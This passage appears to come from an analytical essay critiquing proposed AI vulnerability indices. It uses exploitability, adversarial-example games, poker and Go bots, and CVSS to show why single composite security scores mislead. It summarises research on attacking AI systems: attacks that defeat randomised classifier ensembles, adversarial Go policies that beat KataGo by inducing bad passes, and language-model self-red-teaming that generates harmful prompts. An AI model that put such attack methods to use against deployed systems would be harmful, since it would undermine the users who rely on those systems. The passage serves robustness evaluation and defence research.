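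It isn't a good measure of distance from equilibrium either, because it depends only on the player who is closest to a best response. If Ben switches to always showing tails while Anna stays at 60% heads, his distance from a best response falls to zero, and so does the estimate, even though Ben is now winning as much from Anna as he can.

### Exploitability

*Exploitability* is how much worse a strategy does than equilibrium play when the opponent plays the best response to it. If Anna shows heads 60% of the time, Ben's best response is to always show tails. He then wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, so she loses 0.2 pennies per round on average. She would break even in equilibrium, so her exploitability is 0.2. It would be 1 if she always showed heads and 0 if she tossed the penny fairly.

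Exploitability avoids the problems with NER. Its value doesn't depend on how anyone breaks ties, because all best responses earn the same amount. It is also on a ratio scale, since losing 0.4 pennies per round is twice as bad as losing 0.2.

Exploitability can also reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in ordinary results. If Ben tosses a fair coin, Anna breaks even on average even when she plays heads 60% of the time, so she could play him for years without learning that a better opponent would win money from her.

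A system with zero exploitability can still be unsafe. If a game favours the attacker, even a defender who plays perfectly loses, but by as little as possible.

To compute exploitability, somebody has to specify the players, everything each of them can do, and what each outcome is worth to them. This takes two sentences for matching pennies, but for an AI system every part requires judgement. Kereopa-Yorke says that the players are the system's components or its users and that the payoffs come from its objectives or performance metrics, but leaves most of the specification to the reader. If the list of actions omits something, the result applies to a different game. For example, a cheque reader might be unexploitable by anyone who alters cheques, but that wouldn't protect against a forger who bribes the clerk.

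Payoffs can change which system is best. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021), Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues analyse a game in which attacking and defending both carry penalties. One penalty for defending is that it usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. In a well-known experiment they cite, adversarial training reduced this accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculate that the undefended classifier would be right more often overall if fewer than about 17% of inputs were adversarial. This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. A bank that loses far more from an accepted forgery than from a misread genuine cheque should defend its cheque reader even when attacks are much rarer than that.

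Calculating exploitability exactly also requires a best response, which may be impossible to compute for a complex system. But any legal strategy for the opponent gives a lower bound. If an opponent wins 0.1 pennies per round from Anna, her exploitability is at least 0.1. An opponent who wins nothing doesn't give an upper bound, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a system is safe.

### The game between a classifier and an attacker

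Adversarial examples fit this framework. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a defender chooses a classifier to minimize errors, and an attacker moves each input by up to a fixed distance to maximize them.

If attacks carry no penalty, this game can have a trivial equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose two kinds of input have values that follow overlapping bell curves. The attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the decision boundary, even when this achieves nothing, and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

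Pinot and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for each input the attacker moves, or for the distance moved, to represent computing costs or the risk of detection. They prove that the game then has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker moves only inputs that are close enough to cross the boundary. The defender can then do better by changing the labels near the old boundary, which gives the attacker a reason to change its attack. If each keeps responding to the other's last move, they cycle endlessly, as players would in matching pennies.

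One consequence is that an attack designed to work on every classifier is never as effective against a particular classifier as one tailored to it. This supports adding tailored attacks to a standard test, as described in the previous section. Another consequence is that adversarial training can't produce a perfect defence, because once a classifier has learned to resist the best attack against it, a different attack becomes the best one.

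Randomizing helps a classifier's defender, as it helps a player in matching pennies. Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any single classifier, some random mixture of it with a second one does better against the worst attack. The second classifier is the defender's best response to the strongest attack on the first, so an alteration that fools one tends to fail on the other. The attacker doesn't know which classifier will handle a given input, so some attacks succeed only part of the time.

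This proof considers only attackers who don't randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. In their example, inputs are points on a line. Half are blue and lie at 0, and the other half are red, split equally between –1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One calls an input red only if it is left of –0.5, and the other only if it is right of +0.5.

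Without an attack, each classifier misses the red inputs on one side, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. Under attack, each is always wrong. Against the left-hand classifier, for example, the attacker moves the blue inputs to –1 and the red inputs from –1 to 0.

If the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use, the attacker can still make every red input look blue. But he has to guess which way to move each blue input, and he guesses wrong half the time, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker also tosses a coin to decide which way to move each blue input, the defender can't gain by favouring either classifier. Neither side can then improve on its own, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

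Meunier and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When both sides can randomise, the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. Game theorists call this rate the *value* of the game. Approximate equilibria, where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy, therefore always exist. An exact equilibrium requires extra conditions, such as a finite number of classifiers to choose from.

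Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, propose an algorithm for finding a mixed equilibrium. They prove that an idealised version, which updates continuously instead of in steps, converges to one.

### The value of the game as an index

The value of the game is the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than the quality of any particular product. A product can be scored by its exploitability, which is its error rate under the best attack minus the value of the game. In the example above, the left-hand classifier has an exploitability of 100% minus 75%, or 25 percentage points.

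Comparing a model's error rate under the best attack with the value of the game would make robust accuracy more informative. Suppose the best attack makes a cheque reader wrong on 45% of cheques. If the value of the game is 40%, the reader is almost as good as it could be, and the bank should probably not rely on automatic reading. If the value is 10%, the bank should look for a better reader.

But the value depends on which classifiers the defender may use. Suppose the defender in the example may also use a classifier that labels every input blue. It mislabels all the red inputs and none of the blue ones, so its error rate is 50% whatever the attacker does, compared with 75% for the mixture. No classifier can guarantee less than 50%, because the attacker can move every red input to 0, where it looks exactly like a blue one. If all classifiers are allowed, the value of the game is therefore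 50%, and a classifier that ignores its input is optimal. The left-hand classifier's exploitability doubles to 50 points, although the classifier itself has not changed.

In this game, the attacker's only move is to alter inputs by up to a fixed amount. The game leaves out larger alterations, tampering with the training data, model theft and attacks on the surrounding software.

The game also gives the attacker only one try at each input, which makes randomised defences look stronger than they are. Suppose each cheque goes to one of two readers, chosen at random with equal probability, and an altered cheque fools only one of them. A forger who can submit it ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting it past at least once. A possible remedy, from *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), is to make the random choices once, in advance, and let the resulting classifiers vote, so that the same input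 always gets the same answer. With enough classifiers, the vote's performance under attack is provably close to that of the randomised original, with high probability.

Regulators could also turn a game of this kind into a pass mark. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) defines a set of classifiers as robust if no random mix of attacks, however the attacker chooses it, can raise the expected loss to a threshold. The criterion is exact, but checking it is computationally hard.

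### Testing the randomised defences

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RobustBench uses. They trained one classifier adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples that fooled the first, and chose between them at random. Under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, the mixture classified 55% of the photographs correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Without an attack, the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80% compared with 83%.

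The improvement came from a poor estimate of the attacker's best response. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, point out that the attack followed the slope of the two classifiers' average loss. This can produce an alteration that falls between their weak spots and fools neither, even though another of the same size would fool one of them. They designed an attack that works on the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy.

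The table shows their results for one network on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single adversarially trained classifier | Standard | 45.7% |
| Randomised mixture | Standard attack adapted to mixtures | 61.1% |
| Randomised mixture | Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack | 40.7% |

The mixture went from much better than the single classifier to worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same reversal on five network designs and four image datasets. When they varied how often the mixture used each classifier, the best choice was always to use only the adversarially trained one, without randomising.

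This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that a given training method will find it. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which mixing helps and reports a training method that produces robust mixtures. However, the gains may be modest and the mixtures slow to train. Meunier and colleagues' mixtures were only a little over 1% more robust than a single adversarially trained classifier, and training took about four times as long with two models and twelve times as long with four.

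### Poker programs

Poker is a good test of exploitability because its rules specify the players, the actions and the payoffs completely. Two-player limit hold'em also fixes the size of every bet. This leaves about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for a computer to work out the exact best response to a strategy.

In 2015, a program called Cepheus essentially solved this game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that this took over 900 processor-years and that the strategy fills 11 terabytes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a *big blind* per hand from Cepheus. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) That limit is about as close as anyone has come to a trustworthy robustness number for a complicated system.

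The no-limit version, where players can bet any number of their chips, has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The leading programs therefore used a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and included only a few bet sizes. They computed an approximate equilibrium of this game and used it to play the real one. Nobody could compute exact best responses in the full game, so researchers compared programs by having them play each other. At the 2016 computer poker championship, the winning margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

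Lisý and Bowling instead built an opponent to exploit these programs. It uses a program's strategy to calculate, after each bet, how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, looking only one move ahead and assuming that nobody will raise after that. The method is crude, but the opponent makes only legal moves, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

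A poker player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested was far more exploitable than that, and would have lost less to the test opponent by folding every hand. They tested the second- and third-placed programs from 2016, but not the winner. Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical.

They also tested their method on a strategy that always calls, whatever its cards. When each player starts with 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait for the last card and bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. This happens on half of all hands, and the bet wins three-quarters of the time. The expected gain is therefore

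½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

The method found very different amounts of this, depending on which actions it could use.

| Actions available to the exploiting opponent | Winnings per hand (big blinds) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 |
| Bets allowed in all four rounds | 34 |
| Bets allowed only in the last two rounds | 49 |
| True best response | 50 |

With more freedom to bet, the method won less because it bet everything too early. A tester who reported only the first row would have given a perfect score to one of the worst possible strategies.

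### Superhuman Go programs

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly. One might expect the best programs to have few serious weaknesses, because they are much stronger than humans and learn by playing against themselves (*self-play*). Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which would be unexploitable.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversarial programs could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and KataGo didn't learn during the games.

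The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant that KataGo lost under the scoring rules, not by playing good Go.

The researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing was harmless, then trained a new adversary. This one exploited a different weakness, which is that KataGo doesn't detect when a large ring-shaped group of its stones is about to be captured. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The original KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

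These win rates give lower bounds on exploitability. If the players draw lots for who goes first and both play perfectly, each has a 50% chance of winning. A 72% win rate under those conditions would mean an exploitability of at least 22 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to ordinary amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. No single strength rating can predict all three results. Any index that ranks systems by their results against a fixed set of opponents may therefore be no help in predicting how they will do against an opponent with an unusual style.

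The second adversary also beat superhuman programs other than KataGo, without having trained against them, and human experts learned its strategy well enough to beat several programs consistently.

Defences have had limited success. The patch stopped the passing trick but not the attack on ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo adversarially trained against that attack still had the underlying weakness. In 2024, several of the same researchers tried three more defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

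The poker and Go results show that a system can do extremely well against its usual opponents and still be highly exploitable. They are weaker evidence of how much a system will lose in practice, which depends on whether anybody looks for the weakness and how hard it is to find. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an adversary by the computation it needs as well as its win rate. The second adversary took up to 14% of KataGo's training computation, about a hundred times as much as the first, probably in part because it had to beat KataGo when KataGo used look-ahead. A useful index would give the attacker's win rate for a stated budget, since a weakness that costs $100 to find is more urgent than one that costs $10 million.

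### Language models that attack themselves

Researchers have started to train language models for safety in a similar way. In Self-RedTeam, a method published in 2025, one model alternates between writing prompts meant to produce harmful replies and answering those prompts. Another model judges the result, and training rewards whichever role won. The developers prove that if this process reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will answer any attack safely.

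That condition may well not hold. KataGo also learned by playing itself, and it remained highly exploitable even though Go has far fewer possible moves and an exact rule for who has won. For a language model, the moves are all the texts that somebody could write, so no one can check for an equilibrium by computing best responses. The judge also determines the payoffs, so if it labels some harmful replies as safe, the defender can still give those replies at equilibrium.

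The payoffs also have to reward useful answers, because otherwise a model that refuses every request is unexploitable.

Self-play of this kind is a training method and doesn't by itself produce a vulnerability score. In an invented example, the attacking role succeeds 40% of the time early in training and 5% at the end. The defender may have become much safer, or the attacker may have stopped exploring and kept trying variations on an attack that no longer works. Because the attacker and defender change together, we can't tell from the 5% which happened.

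To get a meaningful number, testers could freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it with a stated amount of computing power, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. They could also check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. If the new attacker succeeded 60% of the time, the earlier 5% would have been misleading. If it also reached only 5%, that would be better evidence of safety, but still only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could do.

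## Combining several measures into one score

SCI, LEAIS and NER each have serious faults, but suppose somebody fixed them all. A bank choosing a cheque reader would then have three numbers for every product and would still have to decide which one to buy. Kereopa-Yorke suggests adding the numbers together:

Security_Score(A) = w₁ × SCI(A) + w₂ × LEAIS(A) + w₃ × NER(A)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can't be negative, and they add up to 1. They should reflect how important each measure is in a given context.

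### The sign error

Of the measures in this sum, Kereopa-Yorke treats a high SCI or LEAIS as a sign of danger but a high NER as a sign of safety. The table shows what happens if all three run from 0 to 10 and have equal weights.

| System | SCI | LEAIS | NER | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on every measure | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Worst on every measure | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Simple and stable, but easy to manipulate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
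| Complex and unstable, but hard to manipulate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Kereopa-Yorke doesn't specify whether a high or a low score is better, and neither works. Choosing the lowest score favors systems that are easy to manipulate, while choosing the highest favors complex and unstable ones. Because the weights can't be negative, changing them solves this only if NER, or both of the other measures, gets a weight of zero.

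His three-dimensional plot has the same fault. He considers systems near the origin more secure, but NER is zero there, which is its worst value. LEAIS adds another problem because it is a logarithm and can be negative. A system with a LEAIS of –5 is more stable than one with a LEAIS of 0, but it is farther from the origin, at the same distance as a system with a LEAIS of +5.

Subtracting NER instead of adding it fixes the sign error, so that a lower score is always better, but it doesn't solve the harder problems.

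### Weights as exchange rates

The repaired score still combines quantities of very different sizes. The compressed version of Llama 3 8B had an SCI of about 646,000. NER is a distance between two sets of probabilities, so it can't exceed about 1.41 if the distance is Euclidean. With equal weights, a difference of 10 in SCI, which is less than 0.002%, would outweigh the entire range of NER, so the score would in effect rank systems by file size.

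Different weights can correct this, but their ratios then determine how much of one measure counts as equal to a given amount of another. If the bank wants the full range of NER to count for as much as halving that model's SCI, w₃ has to be about 228,000 times w₁. To justify that ratio, someone would have to show that the two improvements prevent about the same amount of harm. A general sense that NER is "important" isn't enough, partly because the right weight depends on the units. For example, calculating LEAIS with base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones divides its values by 2.3, so its weight relative to the others has to be 2.3 times larger to express the same judgement.

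Economists and statisticians have the same difficulty when they rank countries by competitiveness or innovation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, sets out steps for them to follow. They start with a theory of what the index should measure, choose the variables, fill in missing data and examine how the variables relate to each other. They then put the variables on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Finally, they test how much the ranking depends on their choices. Kereopa-Yorke goes almost directly from choosing the variables to weighting them.

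The handbook covers ways to derive weights from statistics, experts and public opinion. For example, a group of experts advised the OECD on the variables and weights for a later index of fiscal advocacy. Experts could do the same for AI security, but they would have no record of how SCI, LEAIS or NER relates to actual failures.

### How a bad product can change the winner

A common way to deal with different units is *min-max normalisation*. For each measure, the best system in the comparison gets 0, the worst gets 1, and the others get values in between according to their distance from the best. The units then cancel out, but each system's score depends on which others are in the comparison.

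Suppose three cheque readers are each scored on two equally weighted measures, where lower values are better. Reader A has the values (2, 6), B has (5, 2) and C has (10, 0). The first measure runs from 2 to 10, so B's rescaled value is (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. The second runs from 0 to 6, so B's rescaled value is 2/6, or 0.33. B's average is 0.35, which is lower than the 0.50 that A and C each get.

Now a fourth company submits reader D, with the values (2, 60). D is no better than A on the first measure and ten times worse on the second, so nobody should buy it. But the second measure now runs from 0 to 60, so the differences between A, B and C are small relative to its range.

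| Reader | Values | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 6) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | (5, 2) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| C | (10, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | (2, 60) | – | 0.50 |

A now beats B, although neither reader has changed. Normalising sets an exchange rate between the measures, and adding D changed that rate. Before D was added, 6 units of the second measure were worth 8 units of the first, so B's advantage of 4 units on the second outweighed its disadvantage of 3 on the first. Now it takes 60 units of the second measure to make up for 8 of the first, so B's advantage is worth only about half a unit of the first. The company that makes A could therefore put it ahead of B by entering a second, very poor product.

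Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this, but whoever fixes them also decides how much a change in one measure counts relative to a change in another, and has to justify that choice. SCI has no natural upper limit, and LEAIS has no lower limit. A cheque reader that always answers "7" scores minus infinity on LEAIS, so including it in the comparison makes the range infinite and the measure impossible to normalise.

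The result can also depend heavily on the weights. Without D, reader B wins only if the first measure gets between about 35% and 64% of the total weight. Below that range C wins, and above it A wins. A publisher who reported only the equal-weight result would hide that any of the three can come first.

### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid units altogether is to use only the order in which each measure ranks the systems. This turns the problem into an election in which the measures vote on the systems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have every property one might want. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, state the theorem for AI benchmarks. Suppose there are at least three systems and at least two measures, and a rule turns the measures' rankings, which may include ties, into one overall result. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

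- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is always a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every measure puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each measure orders those two, and not on any other system.
- No single measure always gets its way.

The simplest rule ranks X above Y if X scores better on more measures than Y does, but this can produce a cycle, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Gordienko and colleagues found one in HELM, a public evaluation suite, when they compared three older language models on exam questions in formal logic.

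| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers searched over sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

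Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but it makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. In the subject of world history, adding a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives a small example of how adding a model can change the ranking of two others. Two models are tied after nine tasks, with ten head-to-head wins each. A new model then enters. One of the tied models beats it on all nine tasks and the other on only six, so the first takes the lead, although their results against each other have not changed.

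Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, not rules that use the scores themselves, as Zhang and Hardt point out, so it doesn't prove that a single security score is impossible. A weighted sum with fixed units and fixed weights always gives a consistent ranking, and adding another system never changes the order of the existing ones. But using the scores helps only if their units are comparable. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when the zero and the unit of each scale are arbitrary. Min-max normalisation is consistent with Sen's result. It makes the units irrelevant, but it does so by letting other systems affect the order of A and B, as reader D showed.

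### When measures agree

The theorem also assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real measures often produce more orderly combinations. Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

They also describe conditions that guarantee a consistent result. One is *single-peakedness*, which holds if one can line the models up, for example from small to large, so that every measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the farther they are from it in either direction. If the number of measures is odd and at least three, majority voting then satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

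Majority voting was consistent every time when it combined three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases when it combined one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency. SCI, LEAIS and NER are more like the mixed set, since Kereopa-Yorke chose them to capture different aspects of security.

Zhang and Hardt found a similar trade-off in 18 benchmarks that combine several tasks. The more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking changed when they made an irrelevant change to the benchmark. In benchmarks that average scores, for example, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average.

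*Principal component analysis* can show how much a single number would leave out before any measures are combined. It finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between systems. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, the best such sum explained 67.1% of the variation in results across whole benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. A single number would therefore describe an agent's benchmark results fairly well, but its results on particular tasks much less well. This matters for vulnerability because an attacker needs only one task on which the system fails. Nobody appears to have run this check on SCI, LEAIS and NER.

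### How an average hides a fatal weakness

In a weighted sum, a strong result on one measure makes up for a weak result on another. This is called *compensation*, and it is often reasonable. For example, a buyer may accept a slower cheque reader if it is more accurate. But a reader that resists altered images perfectly and lets anyone on the internet approve payments is insecure, even if a weighted sum gives it a middling score.

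Averaging several measures can hide a very low value in one of them, as a robustness score from engineering shows. In *Multidimensional robustness analysis for optimizing complex systems*, Paiva, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) average a system's performance, complexity and stability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher is better on all three scales, so the score avoids Kereopa-Yorke's sign error. They give the example of a system with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which scores 0.57, and conclude that the metric adequately captures such differences. But a system with values of 1, 0.7 and 0 gets the same score, although it has no stability.

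Their complexity index also differs from SCI. It compares a system with a baseline version that works well, and deducts points if the system is simpler or more complex than the baseline. A system twice as complex as the baseline gets 0. Beyond that point the score rises again, so a system three times as complex gets a perfect 1. The systems in their results stay close enough to the baseline to avoid this.

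Paiva and colleagues tested the composite on computer simulations of an intensive care unit, a computer's process scheduler and an electric car. For each, an algorithm searched for the settings with the highest composite score. In the best settings, performance contributed about 30% of the total and complexity and stability about 35% each. The researchers interpret this as a sign that robust systems are balanced, but the three numbers were all close to 1, so each would make up about a third of their sum anyway.

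In the intensive care simulation, the algorithm could change both the number of beds and the rate of adverse events, such as accidents and negligence. All five of the best settings had a lower rate of adverse events than the baseline, but a hospital can't directly choose that rate. The scores were also so close together that a small discrepancy could change the ranking. The three components published for the top setting average 0.889, not the reported 0.892, and a score of 0.889 would put it third.

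The search selected settings by their composite score, and the same score then served as evidence that the search had succeeded. A real test would take the settings with the best composite scores and those with the best performance alone, put both through the same sudden rush of patients, and count how many patients each lost or failed to admit.

### Alternatives to a weighted sum

Several other methods limit compensation, and each has its own drawbacks.

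The *geometric mean* of n components is the nth root of their product. Paiva and colleagues' example of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 would score 0.46, and the system with zero stability would score 0. Changing a component's units doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every system's score by the same factor. But the method works only for components that can't be negative, which rules out LEAIS.

Scoring a system by its *worst component* makes sense when an attacker looks for the weakest point. The components still need a common scale, or nobody can tell which is worst. With min-max normalisation, the winner again changes from B to A when reader D is added.

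Publishing each component separately, as a *vector* or dashboard, loses no information. Mazziotta (2024), in slides from the Italian Institute of Statistics, argues for combining indicators because people can't see more than three dimensions. That is a good argument against a dashboard for the 31 classes of vulnerability that RAND's researchers identified, but a weak argument for combining SCI, LEAIS and NER, since they are only three measures.

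A *partial ordering* ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Under this rule, Reader A ranks above D, while A, B and C remain unranked against each other. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) compares optimisation algorithms this way to avoid forcing them into a single order. A partial ordering needs no weights, but it settles fewer comparisons as the number of measures grows. If the measures are unrelated and there are no ties, one system beats the other on every measure in a quarter of pairs with three measures, and in about one pair in a billion with 31.

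*Thresholds for each component* work like a roadworthiness test, in which excellent brakes can't make up for broken steering. They suit a regulator because nobody has to decide how much of one component offsets another, and a product's result doesn't depend on other products. But the regulator has to justify every threshold separately, and a product that narrowly misses one fails even if it is outstanding on the rest.

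A shortlist of models can also be enough. Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking first for a consistent majority ranking, then, if there is none, for a model that beats every other, and failing that, for the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, this procedure produced a consistent ranking for 40 and a single winner for another 21. For all but one of the remaining 19, it produced a shortlist that left out at least one model.

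### The case for a single score

The best defence of a single score is that the decision has only two outcomes. The bank either buys the reader or doesn't, and a regulator either approves it or refuses. Without a formula, they still have to weigh the components, perhaps inconsistently and in a way nobody can check. A bank that buys B instead of A has in effect decided that 4 units of the second measure are worth at least 3 of the first. Writing the weights down lets others challenge them. Security teams already sort software flaws by a composite severity score, CVSS, partly because they can't debate thousands of flaws one at a time.

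This is a good argument for making the weights explicit when somebody has a decision to make, but it doesn't justify one set of weights for everybody. A hospital that fears wrong diagnoses and a bank that fears forgery should weigh the same measurements differently, which they can do only if the publisher reports each measurement as well as the combined score. Some decisions need no weights, because one product is better than the others on every measure or is ruled out by failing a threshold.

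Rankings alone can't always settle which model is better, because they don't record how much each difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always pick the model people would prefer if its data show only which of two answers is better. One model may win more comparisons but lose the one that matters most, such as a medical question where a false answer could do serious harm.

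### Expected loss

*Expected loss* supplies that information by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and adding the results. Suppose a bank makes these estimates for one year (all figures are invented).

| | Reader X | Reader Y |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted | 40 × $2,000 = $80,000 | 10 × $2,000 = $20,000 |
| Genuine cheques misread | 500 × $20 = $10,000 | 1,500 × $20 = $30,000 |
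| Theft of customer data | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | 3% × $5 million = $150,000 |
| Expected loss | $140,000 | $200,000 |

The bank can add these numbers because they are all in dollars. Each weight is the cost of one kind of failure, which the bank's accountants can check. Adding a third reader wouldn't change the comparison between X and Y. Compensation is also legitimate, since a dollar saved on forgeries makes up for a dollar lost on misread cheques. The failures don't have to be independent, as long as the bank doesn't count the same loss twice.

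The calculation also shows which estimate matters most. Y would be the better choice if its chance of a data theft were below 1.8%, so the bank should investigate that chance before debating the cost of a misread cheque.

Expected loss has limits even when the numbers are right. It is the same for a 1% chance of losing $5 million as for a certain loss of $50,000, but a small bank might not survive a $5 million theft. Such a bank should also set a maximum acceptable chance of ruin. The total also depends on whose losses count. A regulator would include harm to customers that the bank doesn't have to pay for.

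We could use SCI, LEAIS and NER in a calculation like this only if somebody showed how much the probability of a loss changes with each one. That evidence would also determine their relative weights.

The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. A bank has records of past forgeries, but it may have to guess the chance of an attack that nobody has tried. If its experts can say only that Y's chance of a data theft is between 1% and 3%, then Y's expected loss is between $100,000 and $200,000. X's expected loss lies inside that range, so the bank doesn't yet know which reader is safer. Giving a single number for Y would hide that uncertainty.

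## Checking scores against real failures

The bank's expected-loss calculation needs a probability for each kind of failure, and estimating those probabilities requires records of real failures. Security teams have such records for ordinary software. They have scored its flaws for about two decades and can check which ones attackers later used. Software flaw scoring is therefore the closest tested precedent for an AI vulnerability score.

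### How CVSS scores a flaw

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates the severity of a known software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed list of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Each answer stands for a number, and a formula combines the numbers. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula for version 3. If the damage stays within one system, it is

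Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Exploitability + Impact

with a maximum of 10. AV (attack vector) depends on where the attacker has to be, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on what access privileges it requires, and UI on whether a user has to take part. C, I and A stand for the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

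Suppose a flaw in a bank's website lets anyone on the internet read customer records but not change them. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, and impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5. The table shows how the score changes if an analyst answers one question differently.

| Reading of the flaw | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs no help | 7.5 | High |
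| A victim has to click on a link first | 6.5 | Medium |
| The attacker needs no help, and the damage reaches other systems | 8.6 | High |

Hellsten and colleagues list complaints about version 2 of CVSS, including a vague question about authentication and a bias towards attacks over a network. Version 3 was meant to fix these problems. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a risk score for AI systems, cites critics who regard CVSS as a proxy for organisational risk rather than a proper index of severity.

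The numbers are also hard to justify. A "high" loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56 and a "low" one as 0.22, although the labels only rank the losses. When the damage reaches other systems, the formula for impact includes a term raised to the 15th power, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show 15 to be better than 10.

People also answer the same CVSS questions differently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 professional CVSS users, who disagreed about the attack vector, user interaction and whether the damage reaches other systems, even for common types of flaw. According to Hellsten and colleagues, some users contradicted their own earlier ratings. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score bug reports, describes a real case in which reading one question differently changes the score by up to 1.4 points.

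SCI, LEAIS and NER would avoid this problem if they were fully defined, because a computer would calculate them. But CVSS scores still depend on who does the scoring, despite several revisions, official guidance and many trained users. Any AI index that relies on human judgement, for instance to list the players and payoffs for NER, is likely to have the same problem.

### Predicting which flaws attackers use

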